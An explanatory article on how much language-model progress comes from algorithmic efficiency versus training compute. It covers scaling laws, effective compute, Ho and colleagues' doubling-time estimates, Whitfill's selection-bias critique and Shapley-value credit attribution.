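# How much of AI progress comes from algorithms and how much from compute

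## What it means to split progress between algorithms and compute

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, improve for two broad reasons. Developers train them with more computing power, and they also get more out of the same computing power through better model designs, better training procedures, and cleaner or more useful data. Researchers call these efficiency gains algorithmic progress. Since about 2020, they have tried to work out how much of the improvement came from algorithmic progress and how much from more computing power, usually by estimating how fast the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance falls.

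The split between algorithms and compute affects who can build capable models, and when. Chips and data centres are expensive and take time to build, but an idea costs the next developer little once it leaks or appears in a paper. According to an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, if efficiency improves quickly and the ideas are easy to copy, a rival can match a leading model soon after its release, and people with far smaller budgets can do so not long after.

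### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (A chip's speed is a different quantity, FLOP per second.) For language models there is a handy approximation, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, use throughout:

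C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (the words and word fragments in the training text). A model with 10 billion parameters that reads 200 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, or 1.2 × 10²². That count leaves out the experiments before the final training run, as well as inference, the computing that a finished model uses each time it answers someone.

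In pre-training, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, developers train a model on an enormous and varied body of data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers may refine the base model by training it further on selected examples or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Reinforcement learning teaches models to reason through a mathematics problem step by step.

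Pre-training teaches a language model to predict the next token, and loss measures how badly it does this. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the average, over all tokens in some test text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If a model always gives the right token a probability of one quarter, its loss is ln 4, about 1.39. If it improves to one half, the loss drops to 0.69. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so 4 and 2 in this example. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, treats loss and perplexity as the same measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), and regards pre-training as building a predictor or, equivalently, a compressor of text.

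Comparing losses only makes sense when the models are tested on the same text. When OpenAI released the figures for 13 of its models in November 2026, it had tested them all on one fixed dataset, taken from its own code and kept out of training (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Even on the same text, the score also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that this makes models from different families hard to compare.

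A bigger limitation is that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). In OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is plainly more capable. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A loss-based measure of efficiency would miss nearly all of that progress.

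What makes loss so useful all the same is its regularity. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss from its size and its data, or from its training compute. The version that Ho and colleagues start from, which Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022, is:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The term with N is the error from the model's finite size, and the term with D is the error from training on a finite amount of text. Researchers estimate A, B, α and β from data. If α were 0.3, each doubling of the number of parameters would shrink the N term by about 19 per cent. Each doubling adds twice as many parameters as the last but lowers the loss by a smaller amount. The improvement is predictable, so a researcher who has fitted the curve for an old method can calculate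 how much compute that method would need to reach a given loss, even one that nobody has reached with it.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Suppose an old method needs 10²² FLOP to reach a certain loss, and a new method reaches the same loss with 5 × 10²¹, half as much. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. The name comes from looking at the same fact the other way round. A developer who keeps spending 10²² FLOP but switches to the new method gets the model that the old method would have produced with 2 × 10²². It is as if the compute budget had doubled, and researchers call this notional larger budget effective compute:

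effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

The comparison is rougher with actual models. Bengio and colleagues count GPT-5 as more efficient than GPT-4.5 because it does better on a range of tests, even though OpenAI probably trained it with less compute.

A company can calculate the gain from its own scaling curves. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The curve for its 2025 algorithms shows that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to do as well, so the gain for the year is a factor of a little over 3.

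This definition doesn't specify where the saving came from, so "algorithmic" progress can include more than better algorithms. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page also includes improvements in data quality and training techniques. Epoch AI's newsletter essay suggests that better data probably accounts for most of the total, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misnomer. Ho and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish better data from better use of data.

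A gain is always relative to an older reference algorithm. A method may have a gain of 2 over last year's method and 50 over one from a decade ago. A single number is also adequate only if the saving is the same for small and large training runs, and for some innovations it isn't.

### Doubling times, yearly factors and orders of magnitude

Some papers report that the compute needed for a given performance halves every so many months, and others that efficiency grows by some factor a year. These are the same claim in different units, because needing half the compute means being twice as efficient. If efficiency doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year. Ho and colleagues estimate a doubling time of roughly 8 months for 2012 to 2023, which gives a yearly factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Conversely, if efficiency grows by a factor of g a year, its doubling time in months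 is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of g.

Small differences in doubling time compound into large ones, as the last column shows. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

| Doubling time | Factor per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Factor over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4 | 0.15 | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 2 | 0.30 | 32 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 0.45 | 180 |
| 5.2 months | 5 | 0.70 | 3,000 |
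| 3.6 months | 10 | 1.0 | 100,000 |

The 5.2-month row shows the growth of training compute itself. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (version of 5 November 2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. An earlier Epoch AI summary gives a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6 for the yearly growth factor.

This trend measures how much arithmetic developers do, so it already includes a good deal of hardware progress. Epoch AI reports that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year and that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 per cent more performance each year. Together these imply 5.2-fold growth in compute a year, close to the measured rate, although the chip figure covers only the years since 2023. Better chips therefore count as compute progress, and algorithmic progress is the improvement that the number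 of operations doesn't explain.

The most capable models also don't always come from the largest training runs. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a statement from Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier of capability, used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting post-training.

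Effective compute is the product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, so growth in the two multiplies. Ho and colleagues extrapolate their estimate to a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms between 2014 and 2023. Combined with roughly a million-fold growth in physical compute, that makes effective compute about 22 billion times larger. They are wary of the 22,000-fold figure because no pair of models in their data shows a saving that large.

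Algorithms contributed a factor of 22,000 and compute a factor of 1 million, which multiply to a total gain of 22 billion. A product can't be divided into shares directly, but taking logarithms turns it into a sum. Algorithms then account for 4.3 of the 10.3 orders of magnitude and compute for 6, so compute supplied about 58 per cent of the growth by this measure.

Yearly rates combine the same way. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 2.8 a year (0.45 orders of magnitude) and compute grows by a factor of 5 (0.70), effective compute grows by a factor of about 14 a year (1.15) and doubles roughly every three months. This example only illustrates the arithmetic. The two rates come from different periods, so the result is not an estimate of the current pace.

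### Rate, share and counterfactual

Someone who asks how much algorithms matter may want to know how fast efficiency is improving, what share of past gains came from algorithms, or what would have happened if a particular idea had come earlier. These questions are easy to confuse, and the correct answer to one can be badly wrong for the others.

Algorithms' share of progress can change even when the rate of algorithmic progress stays the same. If efficiency and training compute both double every year, algorithms account for half the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. If efficiency keeps doubling but compute grows fivefold each year, algorithms' share falls to 30 per cent. If compute stops growing, their share rises to 100 per cent. Something like this may have happened in practice. Ho and colleagues find that the relative contribution of algorithms shrank over time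 among leading models, yet they see no clear slowdown in the rate of algorithmic progress. The explanation they find most convincing is that investment in compute grew rapidly.

Counting orders of magnitude is the simplest way to calculate each factor's share of progress. Another way is to measure how much each factor reduced the model's prediction error. This may give different shares, because prediction error is not proportional to effective compute.

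Rates and shares are rough measurements based on models that exist, and better records would improve them. They are hard to estimate mainly because new methods and bigger training runs tended to arrive together, so it is often unclear from the data which of the two caused an improvement.

Measured rates and shares of progress are not enough to estimate what would have happened if an idea had come earlier. That also requires a model of how the inputs to AI research affect one another. Suppose an idea with a compute-equivalent gain of 2 had arrived a year early. As a first guess, developers would have had twice the effective compute for that year, which equals about five months of ordinary growth if training compute grows fivefold a year. This estimate depends on two assumptions that the measurements don't establish: that the idea would have helped as much on the smaller training runs of a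 year earlier, and that developers would still have bought the same chips and made the same other discoveries.

Davidson's hypothetical company shows that the gain from new algorithms can depend on the compute used to measure it. At the company's 2026 compute, its new algorithms had a gain of a little over 3. If the company had trained them with only the 10²⁵ FLOP it used in 2025, the old algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, a gain of 2.5. Both figures are correct, but only the smaller one describes what the new algorithms would have done if the company's compute had not grown.

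Algorithmic discoveries also depend on compute, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, ask what would happen to the length of tasks that AI systems can complete if compute grew more slowly. Historical trends in task length and compute are not enough to answer this, so they add one model of how task length depends on compute and algorithms, and another of how spending on compute spills over into algorithmic progress. The spillover model assumes there is no runaway process in which software improves itself without more hardware, so someone who thinks such a process is possible could accept all their data and still reject the forecast.

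A dispute over what has sped up research at Anthropic shows how much an assumption of this kind can change a result. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI was responsible for 80 per cent of the recent acceleration there. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments, and that this extra compute accounts for part of the acceleration. When the model includes these purchases, AI's share falls below 50 per cent.

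## Statistical estimates from models published between 2012 and 2023

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress from existing models is to pick a level of performance and track how the compute needed to reach it changes over time. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition in 2020. They found that the compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months.

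The estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the performance target. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated that the compute needed to label 60 per cent of test images correctly halved every 7.7 months, while that needed for 88 per cent halved every 0.7 months. Early methods could reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, so better algorithms seem to add little. They seem to add much more when the target is hard, because early methods might not reach it with any realistic amount of compute.

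Erdil and Besiroglu fitted one formula to all their models at once, with publication year as an input, so they didn't have to choose a target. Two years later, Ho and colleagues applied the same idea to language models and estimated a doubling time of roughly 8 months.

### The first version, for image recognition

Erdil and Besiroglu used about a hundred models with published results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In their formula, a model's accuracy depends on a score for compute and a similar score for data. The one for compute is:

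compute score = constant + a × ln(compute) + b × (year − 2012)

Doubling the compute raises the score by a × ln 2, and each year of algorithmic progress raises it by b. Algorithmic progress therefore takes (a × ln 2)/b years to raise the score as much as a doubling of compute does. With the estimates a = 0.154 and b = 0.159, this takes 0.67 years, or about 8 months.

Bootstrapping estimates this uncertainty by refitting the formula to many random samples drawn, with repeats, from the dataset. It gave an average doubling time of 8.95 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months. This means efficiency improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year, though the data were compatible with anything from 1.4 to 10.

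Erdil and Besiroglu used a constant rate of progress in their formula because they had too few models, most of them from the later years, to estimate a rate for each year. They warn that their result is not evidence that the pace was steady. They found that algorithms and compute contributed about equally to the gains in accuracy.

### Adding the year to a scaling law for language models

Ho and colleagues, including Erdil and Besiroglu, collected perplexity scores for about 400 language models on three standard test sets: Penn Treebank, which consists of newspaper text, and WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, which come from Wikipedia. Most of the scores came from around 200 papers, and the group tested 25 models itself. These tests are narrow, but researchers had used them for so many years that models from 2012 and 2023 can be compared on the same scale.

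The formula needs a model's perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and training set size, and the group had all four for 231 of the models. A little under half were transformers, the design from 2017 that underlies almost all current language models. Most of the rest were older recurrent networks, including LSTMs. The group left out models that look up text in a database or learn from a larger model's outputs, because it expected them to scale differently. It kept at most three models per paper in the main analysis, since models from one paper tend to share ideas.

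In the scaling law L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ, Ho and colleagues replace the number of parameters N and the amount of data D with effective quantities that grow exponentially with time, even if the actual model and dataset stay the same size:

effective N = N × e^(nt)

effective D = D × e^(dt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, n is the yearly growth rate of parameter efficiency, and d is the yearly growth rate of data efficiency. Putting these into the scaling law gives:

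L = E + (A/Nᵅ) × e^(−αnt) + (B/Dᵝ) × e^(−βdt)

Both error terms now shrink as resources increase and as time passes. The regression estimates α and β, which describe the benefit of more resources, and the products αn and βd, which describe the benefit of a later date. Dividing αn by α and βd by β gives n and d.

The doubling time follows in a few steps. Effective data doubles when e^(dt) = 2, which takes (ln 2)/d years, and effective parameters double in (ln 2)/n years. Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. Its doubling time is therefore:

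T = (ln 2)/(n + d)

In the preprint's estimates for data, β is 0.040 and βd is 0.036, so d is 0.90. For parameters, α is 0.068 and αn is 0.004, so n is only 0.06. The sum of d and n is 0.96, and ln 2 divided by 0.96 is 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The published figure of 8.4 months is slightly different because it is the median over 100 bootstrap samples.

The evidence is very weak for the split these numbers imply, with nearly all the progress coming from using data better and almost none from using parameters better. Neither of the two time coefficients differs significantly from zero on its own. In the bootstrap samples, one tends to be high when the other is low, and only their combined effect is reliably positive. Anson Ho, the first author, later wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from data to parameters, while the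 total was much more stable.

### Choosing among about 90 specifications

There are many reasonable ways to include time as a variable in a scaling law, and Ho and colleagues tried 15 structures. In some, only data efficiency or only parameter efficiency improves. Others have a separate rate of progress for each test set, or different exponents for transformers. The researchers combined each structure with six strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the estimated coefficients small, which makes about 90 specifications.

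They compared these specifications by leave-one-out cross-validation, which means fitting the formula to every language model except one, predicting the loss of the missing one, and repeating this for each model. The best specification had a mean squared error of 0.0485. They preferred one with an error of 0.0486 because it has two fewer parameters and gives a single rate of progress rather than one for each test set. Its predictions account for about 91 per cent of the variation in the held-out results. It omits the E term, the irreducible loss, because the data were too noisy to estimate it.

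Formulas with no time term did clearly worse, with errors of 0.063 to 0.067. So something besides the size of models and datasets improved over these years.

The comparison is weaker evidence about what form the improvement took. In the preferred formula, a new method saves the same fraction of resources at every scale. Progress could instead change the exponents α and β, which would make the saving depend on the model's size. A formula with only changing exponents did about as badly as one with no progress, but a formula that allowed both kinds of progress had an error of 0.0486, the same as the preferred one. Ho and colleagues set it aside because the estimated changes in the exponents were very small. Since the two formulas predict equally well, the dataset is not strong evidence against scale-dependent innovations.

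They also rejected a simpler formula that uses total compute instead of N and D. It gave doubling times of 1 to 5 months but predicted very poorly, with an error of 0.72. It is also implausible because it treats a model with one parameter and 10²⁴ training tokens as equal to a model with a trillion parameters and a trillion training tokens.

### The estimate and its intervals

The paper was released as a preprint in March 2024 and appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, with different numbers. Both versions give one result for the preferred formula and another that pools the estimates from several formulas.

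| Version | Preferred formula | Several formulas pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3) | 7.8 months (95% interval: 1.5 to 17.6) |
| NeurIPS | 6.1 months (90% interval: 3.3 to 11.3) | 7.5 months (90% interval: 1.7 to 22.5) |

The preprint pools its ten best specifications, while the NeurIPS version pools a wider set. The pooled interval in the NeurIPS version is labelled 95 per cent in the main text but 90 per cent in the abstract and an appendix.

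Both abstracts report that the required compute halved about every 8 months. The preprint's abstract gives a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months, and the NeurIPS abstract gives a 90 per cent interval of 2 to 22 months. Much of this widening within a year comes from reporting a different interval, since the first is for the preferred formula and the second is for the pool. The pooled interval also widened a little. Its upper end rose from 17.6 to 22.5 months, even though a 90 per cent interval should be narrower than a 95 per cent one.

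The pooled interval is the better guide because nobody knows which formula is right, but it is very wide. Its doubling times range from 22 months, which means efficiency improves about 1.5-fold a year, to 2 months, which means it improves 64-fold. Ho and colleagues doubt the fast end and say they include it for transparency.

The newsletter essay gives the result as threefold a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 64, and explains that the interval is wider than in the original paper because the data were updated. In doubling times, the interval is 2 to about 21 months, which is practically the same as the NeurIPS interval, so the estimate is no less precise than that one. The essay also mentions that the economist Parker Whitfill found a bug in the paper's code, but the bug had little effect on the numbers.

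The central estimate of the doubling time changes little under some changes to the method. In the preprint, it is 8.8 months with an irreducible loss term, 8.0 months with an adjustment for vocabulary size, and 8.1 months with a correction for similarities between models from the same paper. The estimate depends more on how training data is counted. The main analysis uses the size of the dataset, but many models are trained on the same data several times. When Ho and colleagues counted the tokens from every pass, and dropped about 90 models for which they didn't know the number of passes, the doubling time fell to 3.5 months. When they kept those models and assumed a single pass, it was 9.1 months.

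As a rough check, they also used the fixed-target method. In the preprint, the compute needed to match three earlier language models halved every 5.9, 6.9 and 14.9 months. The NeurIPS version has two targets, with halving times of 11.7 and 16.6 months. These results fall within the pooled interval, but they rest on few models and vary with the target, as the image recognition results did.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the pace of progress changed by allowing different rates before and after a chosen year. When they split the data at the start of 2017, progress was much faster afterward, but the difference was small with any other dividing year between 2016 and 2020. They conclude that there is no strong evidence of a large acceleration, and that a moderate one could easily go undetected in their data.

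### Changes in testing that look like progress

In this method, anything that lowers perplexity over time without adding parameters or data counts as algorithmic progress. The group estimates that a year of progress lowers perplexity by only about 10 per cent, and some changes in testing and data have larger effects. For example, splitting text into word fragments instead of whole words lowered the perplexity of one LSTM by about 30 per cent.

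The choice of training text can matter just as much. In one experiment with a model of 1.3 billion parameters, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data, without increasing the total amount, cut perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. That drop equals nearly four years of progress at 10 per cent a year, but at least part of it comes from a closer match between the training text and the test.

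Ho and colleagues argue that such effects mostly add noise or happened only once, so they can't explain a steady trend over a decade. This argument is reasonable for the trend as a whole, but they concede that the switch to word fragments may exaggerate progress from about the time of the first GPT models.

They make a similar calculation for context length, the amount of preceding text a model can use to predict the next token. The yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts may have been 10 to 60 per cent as large as the reduction from all the measured algorithmic progress. Handling longer text is a real improvement, so it arguably belongs in the total, but most people don't think of it when they hear that training became more efficient.

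### The 22,000-fold extrapolation

The paper's best-known figure, a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, is equivalent to doubling every 7.5 months for nine years. That is 14.4 doublings, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000.

Over such a long period, small changes in the doubling time make a large difference to the estimated gain. The preprint's preferred estimate of 8.4 months would give a gain of a factor of about 7,400, and the NeurIPS version's 6.1 months would give more than 200,000. The slow end of the interval, 22 months, would give only about 30.

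Later work doesn't always give the same years for this 22,000-fold gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which tests the number with retraining experiments, gives the period as 2012 to 2023, the years the whole dataset covers. Ho and colleagues start in 2014 because their earliest model with known training compute dates from that year. The choice of period changes the annual rate, since a 22,000-fold gain is 3.0-fold a year over nine years but 2.5-fold a year over eleven.

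Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive, and their data contain no saving as large as 22,000-fold. This is unsurprising, because observing one directly would require an old model that took 22,000 times as much compute as a modern one to reach the same loss, and early researchers probably did not train language models on anything like that scale.

"Algorithmic progress in language models" raises a more serious concern, that the value of an innovation depends on the size of the training run. Some choices of tokenizer or training settings may stop helping as models grow, so their gains in small models shouldn't count towards the total for a large one. Other innovations may do little for a small model. Transformers, for instance, can be less efficient than LSTMs at small scales.

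One example is the paper's estimate for the Chinchilla scaling law, Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 finding about how to divide compute between a larger model and more data. In the NeurIPS version, switching to this rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.25 for a model the size of GPT-2 and 1.6 for one the size of PaLM, a much larger Google model from 2022. The preprint's figures are higher, at 1.75 and 4, but they also increase with model size.

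Adding a term for transformers to the same formula gives an estimate of their contribution. In the NeurIPS version, the compute-equivalent gain for training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP is 9.6 (90 per cent interval 4.3 to 34.5), which equals nearly two years of average progress. At 10²² FLOP the gain is 8.4, so in this model the transformer's advantage barely changes with scale. This is largely because the formula lowers a transformer's predicted loss by the same percentage at every size.

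For these reasons, Ho and colleagues say their work offers no compelling evidence that developers can combine all the modern innovations and train a tiny model to match a very large one. A 22,000-fold gain would suggest that they can if it applied at every scale.

### Why compute and time are hard to separate

One of the main limitations that Epoch AI lists in its own summary of the paper is that compute and algorithms advanced together.

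A simplified formula shows what goes wrong. Suppose the logarithm of loss falls by s for each unit of growth in ln(compute), and algorithms improve efficiency at a rate r:

ln L = constant − s × (ln C + rt)

If every developer increased compute at exactly the same rate g, then ln C would equal gt plus a constant, and the formula would become:

ln L = constant − s(g + r)t

The data would then determine only the product s(g + r), the yearly fall in ln L. Many combinations of s and r give the same product and so fit the data equally well. Suppose that ln L falls by 0.1 a year and compute grows fivefold a year, so that g is 1.61. If s is 0.05, then r is 0.39, and algorithms improve efficiency about 1.5-fold a year. If s is 0.03, then r is 1.72, and they improve it about 5.6-fold a year.

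Researchers can separate the effects of size and algorithms because developers in the same year train models of very different sizes. Comparing a small model with a large one from the same year shows how much size matters, which gives s, and any improvement between years that size doesn't explain must come from algorithms. The estimate of algorithmic progress therefore relies on the assumption that models from the same year differ only in size.

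### Whitfill's selection-bias argument

The formula that Ho and colleagues use assumes, probably wrongly, that the quality of a developer's algorithms depends only on the date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI, or xAI having better ones than university researchers, in the same year. Developers also decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments, so the size of a model and the quality of its algorithms are likely to be related. Of the two, the regression includes only size.

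Whitfill works this out for training data alone, and the same reasoning applies to the number of parameters. Let q be how much better a developer's algorithms are than the average for that year, on the same logarithmic scale as ln D. If the true rate of algorithmic progress is r, then:

ln L = constant − β × (ln D + rt + q)

The regression leaves out q. Suppose that ln D grows by g a year and that, among models from the same year, q rises by an average of k for each extra unit of ln D. k is positive if developers with more data also have better algorithms on average, and negative if they have worse ones.

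Among models from the same year, an extra unit of ln D appears to lower ln L by β(1 + k), because part of the benefit really comes from q. This is the value that the regression gives for β. Between years, ln L falls by β(g + r). The regression attributes β(1 + k)g of this to the growth in data and the rest to algorithms. Dividing that remainder by β(1 + k) gives the estimated rate of algorithmic progress:

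estimated r = (r + g)/(1 + k) − g

If k is zero, the estimate is correct. If k is positive, the estimate is too low, because some of the effect of good algorithms is attributed to data, which then seem to explain too much of the improvement over time. If k is between −1 and 0, the estimate is too high. For example, with r = 0.5 and g = 1, a k of 0.2 gives an estimate of 0.25, and a k of −0.2 gives 0.875.

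The bias could go in either direction. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make k positive. But a company with much better algorithms might be able to release the leading model with a modest amount of data and have no reason to use more, which would make k negative.

Whitfill simulated how large the error could be. He kept the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data, set the true rate of progress at 45 per cent a year, and generated artificial results with different correlations between dataset size and algorithm quality. The regression gave an average of 16.5 per cent a year when the correlation was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. These results depend on how much algorithm quality varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume, and he advises against taking the exact figures seriously.

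He also offers tentative evidence that the published estimate is too high. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed have no selection problem, and they give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' regression gives about 0.04. Their estimate of progress is a time coefficient divided by β, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 would make estimated progress about nine times slower and lengthen a doubling time of 8 months to about six years.

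Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and there is good reason to discount it. It changes β but leaves the time coefficient unchanged, even though in his own derivation an error in one causes an error in the other. If β were 0.37, data growth of about 12 per cent a year would explain the whole yearly fall in loss. Training sets grew much faster than that, so algorithms would have had to get worse over the decade. Selection bias therefore can't explain the whole gap between 0.04 and 0.37, at least in this simplified version.

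Ho and colleagues offer another explanation for the gap. About 80 per cent of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and in that range scaling laws with quite different exponents produce curves of similar slope. The missing E term could also contribute to the gap, since the experimental value of 0.37 describes only the loss above the irreducible level. When they added the term, the exponents hardly changed. But that fit put the irreducible loss at about zero, which is not believable for human text, so the test is weak evidence.

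In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho accepts the main criticism. He calls the assumption that all developers have equally good software "clearly false" and describes Whitfill's point as potentially quite devastating for the paper. He still thinks efficiency probably improves severalfold each year, partly because other estimates give similarly high rates. But most of those estimates also come from models that developers chose to train and publish, and Whitfill's objection applies to nearly all such estimates. Ho suggests running experiments that vary compute and algorithms independently or, failing that, looking for cases where a developer's compute changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of its algorithms.

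## How Shapley values share out the credit

The regressions estimate how fast algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues also used theirs to calculate what share of the improvement in language models came from algorithms. Overall, they attribute 5 to 40 per cent to algorithms and 60 to 95 per cent to scaling, meaning larger models and more training data.

These percentages are Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, devised them in the early 1950s for cooperative game theory, which studies groups whose members gain by working together, such as business partners dividing a profit. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition that forms at random. The calculation adds players one at a time, records how much the total rises when a given player joins, and averages that rise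 over every possible order. In studies of AI progress, the players are the causes of improvement and the total is the improvement in a model's performance.

### Why a nonlinear formula has no unique split

Dividing credit would be easy if each cause lowered the loss by a fixed amount. Scaling laws don't work that way, as a simplified one shows:

loss = 10 × (effective compute)^(−0.1)

Suppose effective compute starts at 1. Training compute then grows a million-fold and algorithmic efficiency ten-thousand-fold, so effective compute grows by a factor of 10¹⁰ and the loss falls from 10 to 1. To credit each cause with part of this fall of 9, one can change the causes one at a time:

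| Order | Loss at each step | Fall from algorithms | Fall from compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, then compute | 10 → 3.98 → 1 | 6.02 (67%) | 2.98 (33%) |
| Compute, then algorithms | 10 → 2.51 → 1 | 1.51 (17%) | 7.49 (83%) |
| Average (Shapley value) | | 3.77 (42%) | 5.23 (58%) |

Algorithms get credit for 67 per cent of the fall in loss if they are counted first and 17 per cent if they are counted last. In this formula, a ten-thousand-fold gain in efficiency always cuts the loss by 60 per cent, but that is a drop of about 6 when the loss starts at 10 and only about 1.5 once compute has lowered it to 2.51. We can't tell from history which order to use, because compute and algorithms improved together.

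Algorithms alone would have lowered the loss by 6.02 and compute alone by 7.49. These add up to 13.51, which is 4.51 more than the actual fall, because the two causes overlap. With two causes, the Shapley value subtracts half of this overlap from each. This treats them evenly, but the formula for the loss doesn't require an even split.

For any number of causes, the Shapley value of cause i is:

φᵢ = Σ [s! × (m − s − 1)! / m!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

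Here m is the number of causes, S is a set of causes that leaves out i, s is the number of causes in S, and the sum runs over every such set. The term v(S) is the improvement the formula predicts when the causes in S have their new values and the others keep their old ones. The exclamation mark stands for a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1. The fraction in the first bracket is the probability that exactly the causes in S come before i in a random order. With two causes, this probability is one half for both the empty set and the set containing the other cause, which gives the simple average in the table.

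The usual argument for this rule is that it is the only one with four attractive properties. The credits add up to the whole improvement. Causes that contribute equally in every combination get equal credit, and a cause that never makes any difference gets none. If the result is the sum of two others, each cause's credit is the sum of its credits for those two.

The uniqueness proof applies to players who are either present or absent, but compute and efficiency can take any value in between. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that infinitely many rules have these four properties when the inputs are continuous. One alternative raises all the inputs together in tiny steps and adds up what each contributes along the way. If the output is (x + y)³, and x rises from 0 to 5 while y rises from 0 to 1, the ordinary rule credits y with 46 of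 the total 216, and the small-step rule credits it with 36.

In the example with loss, the small-step rule gives algorithms exactly 40 per cent of the credit if the steps are equal in orders of magnitude. Taking the logarithm of the loss gives the same answer more directly. Each order of magnitude of effective compute lowers the logarithm of the loss by the same amount, so the sequence no longer matters, and algorithms get 40 per cent because they supply 4 of the 10 orders of magnitude.

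### The shares for language models and image recognition

Ho and colleagues paired older models with newer ones and divided the predicted improvement among four causes: more parameters, more data, better use of parameters and better use of data. Algorithms' share is the sum of the last two. The NeurIPS version repeats the calculation with a refitted formula and omits better use of parameters because its share is almost always zero.

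| Older model → newer model | Algorithms' share, preprint | Algorithms' share, NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) → LSTM (2016) | 41% | 44% |
| Recurrent network (2012) → transformer (2018) | 33% | 32% |
| Recurrent network (2012) → GPT-2 | 25% | 33% |
| Recurrent network (2012) → GPT-3 | 19% | 24% |
| LSTM (2016) → transformer (2018) | 21% | 18% |
| LSTM (2016) → GPT-3 | 11% | 10% |
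| Transformer (2018) → GPT-2 | 5% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) → GPT-3 | 7% | 7% |
| Transformer (2018) → Gopher | 13% | 13% |

The range of 5 to 40 per cent therefore covers different pairs of models and is not a confidence interval for a single quantity. The shares are calculated from point estimates of the formula's coefficients, and the table does not include their uncertainty. In the NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues call the shares illustrative.

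Algorithms' share is lower for the later pairs, but this can't be evidence of a slowdown in algorithmic progress, because the preferred formula assumes a constant rate. The share varies with how many years separate the two models and how much bigger the newer one is.

The calculation also uses the formula's predicted losses, which depend on a model's date, size and data but not on its design. So the formula treats the time between the LSTM of 2016 and the transformer of 2018 as two ordinary years, although the field moved to a new architecture. Algorithms get about a fifth of the credit for that period. Larger models get 79 per cent in the preprint, because the number of parameters grew and the amount of data did not.

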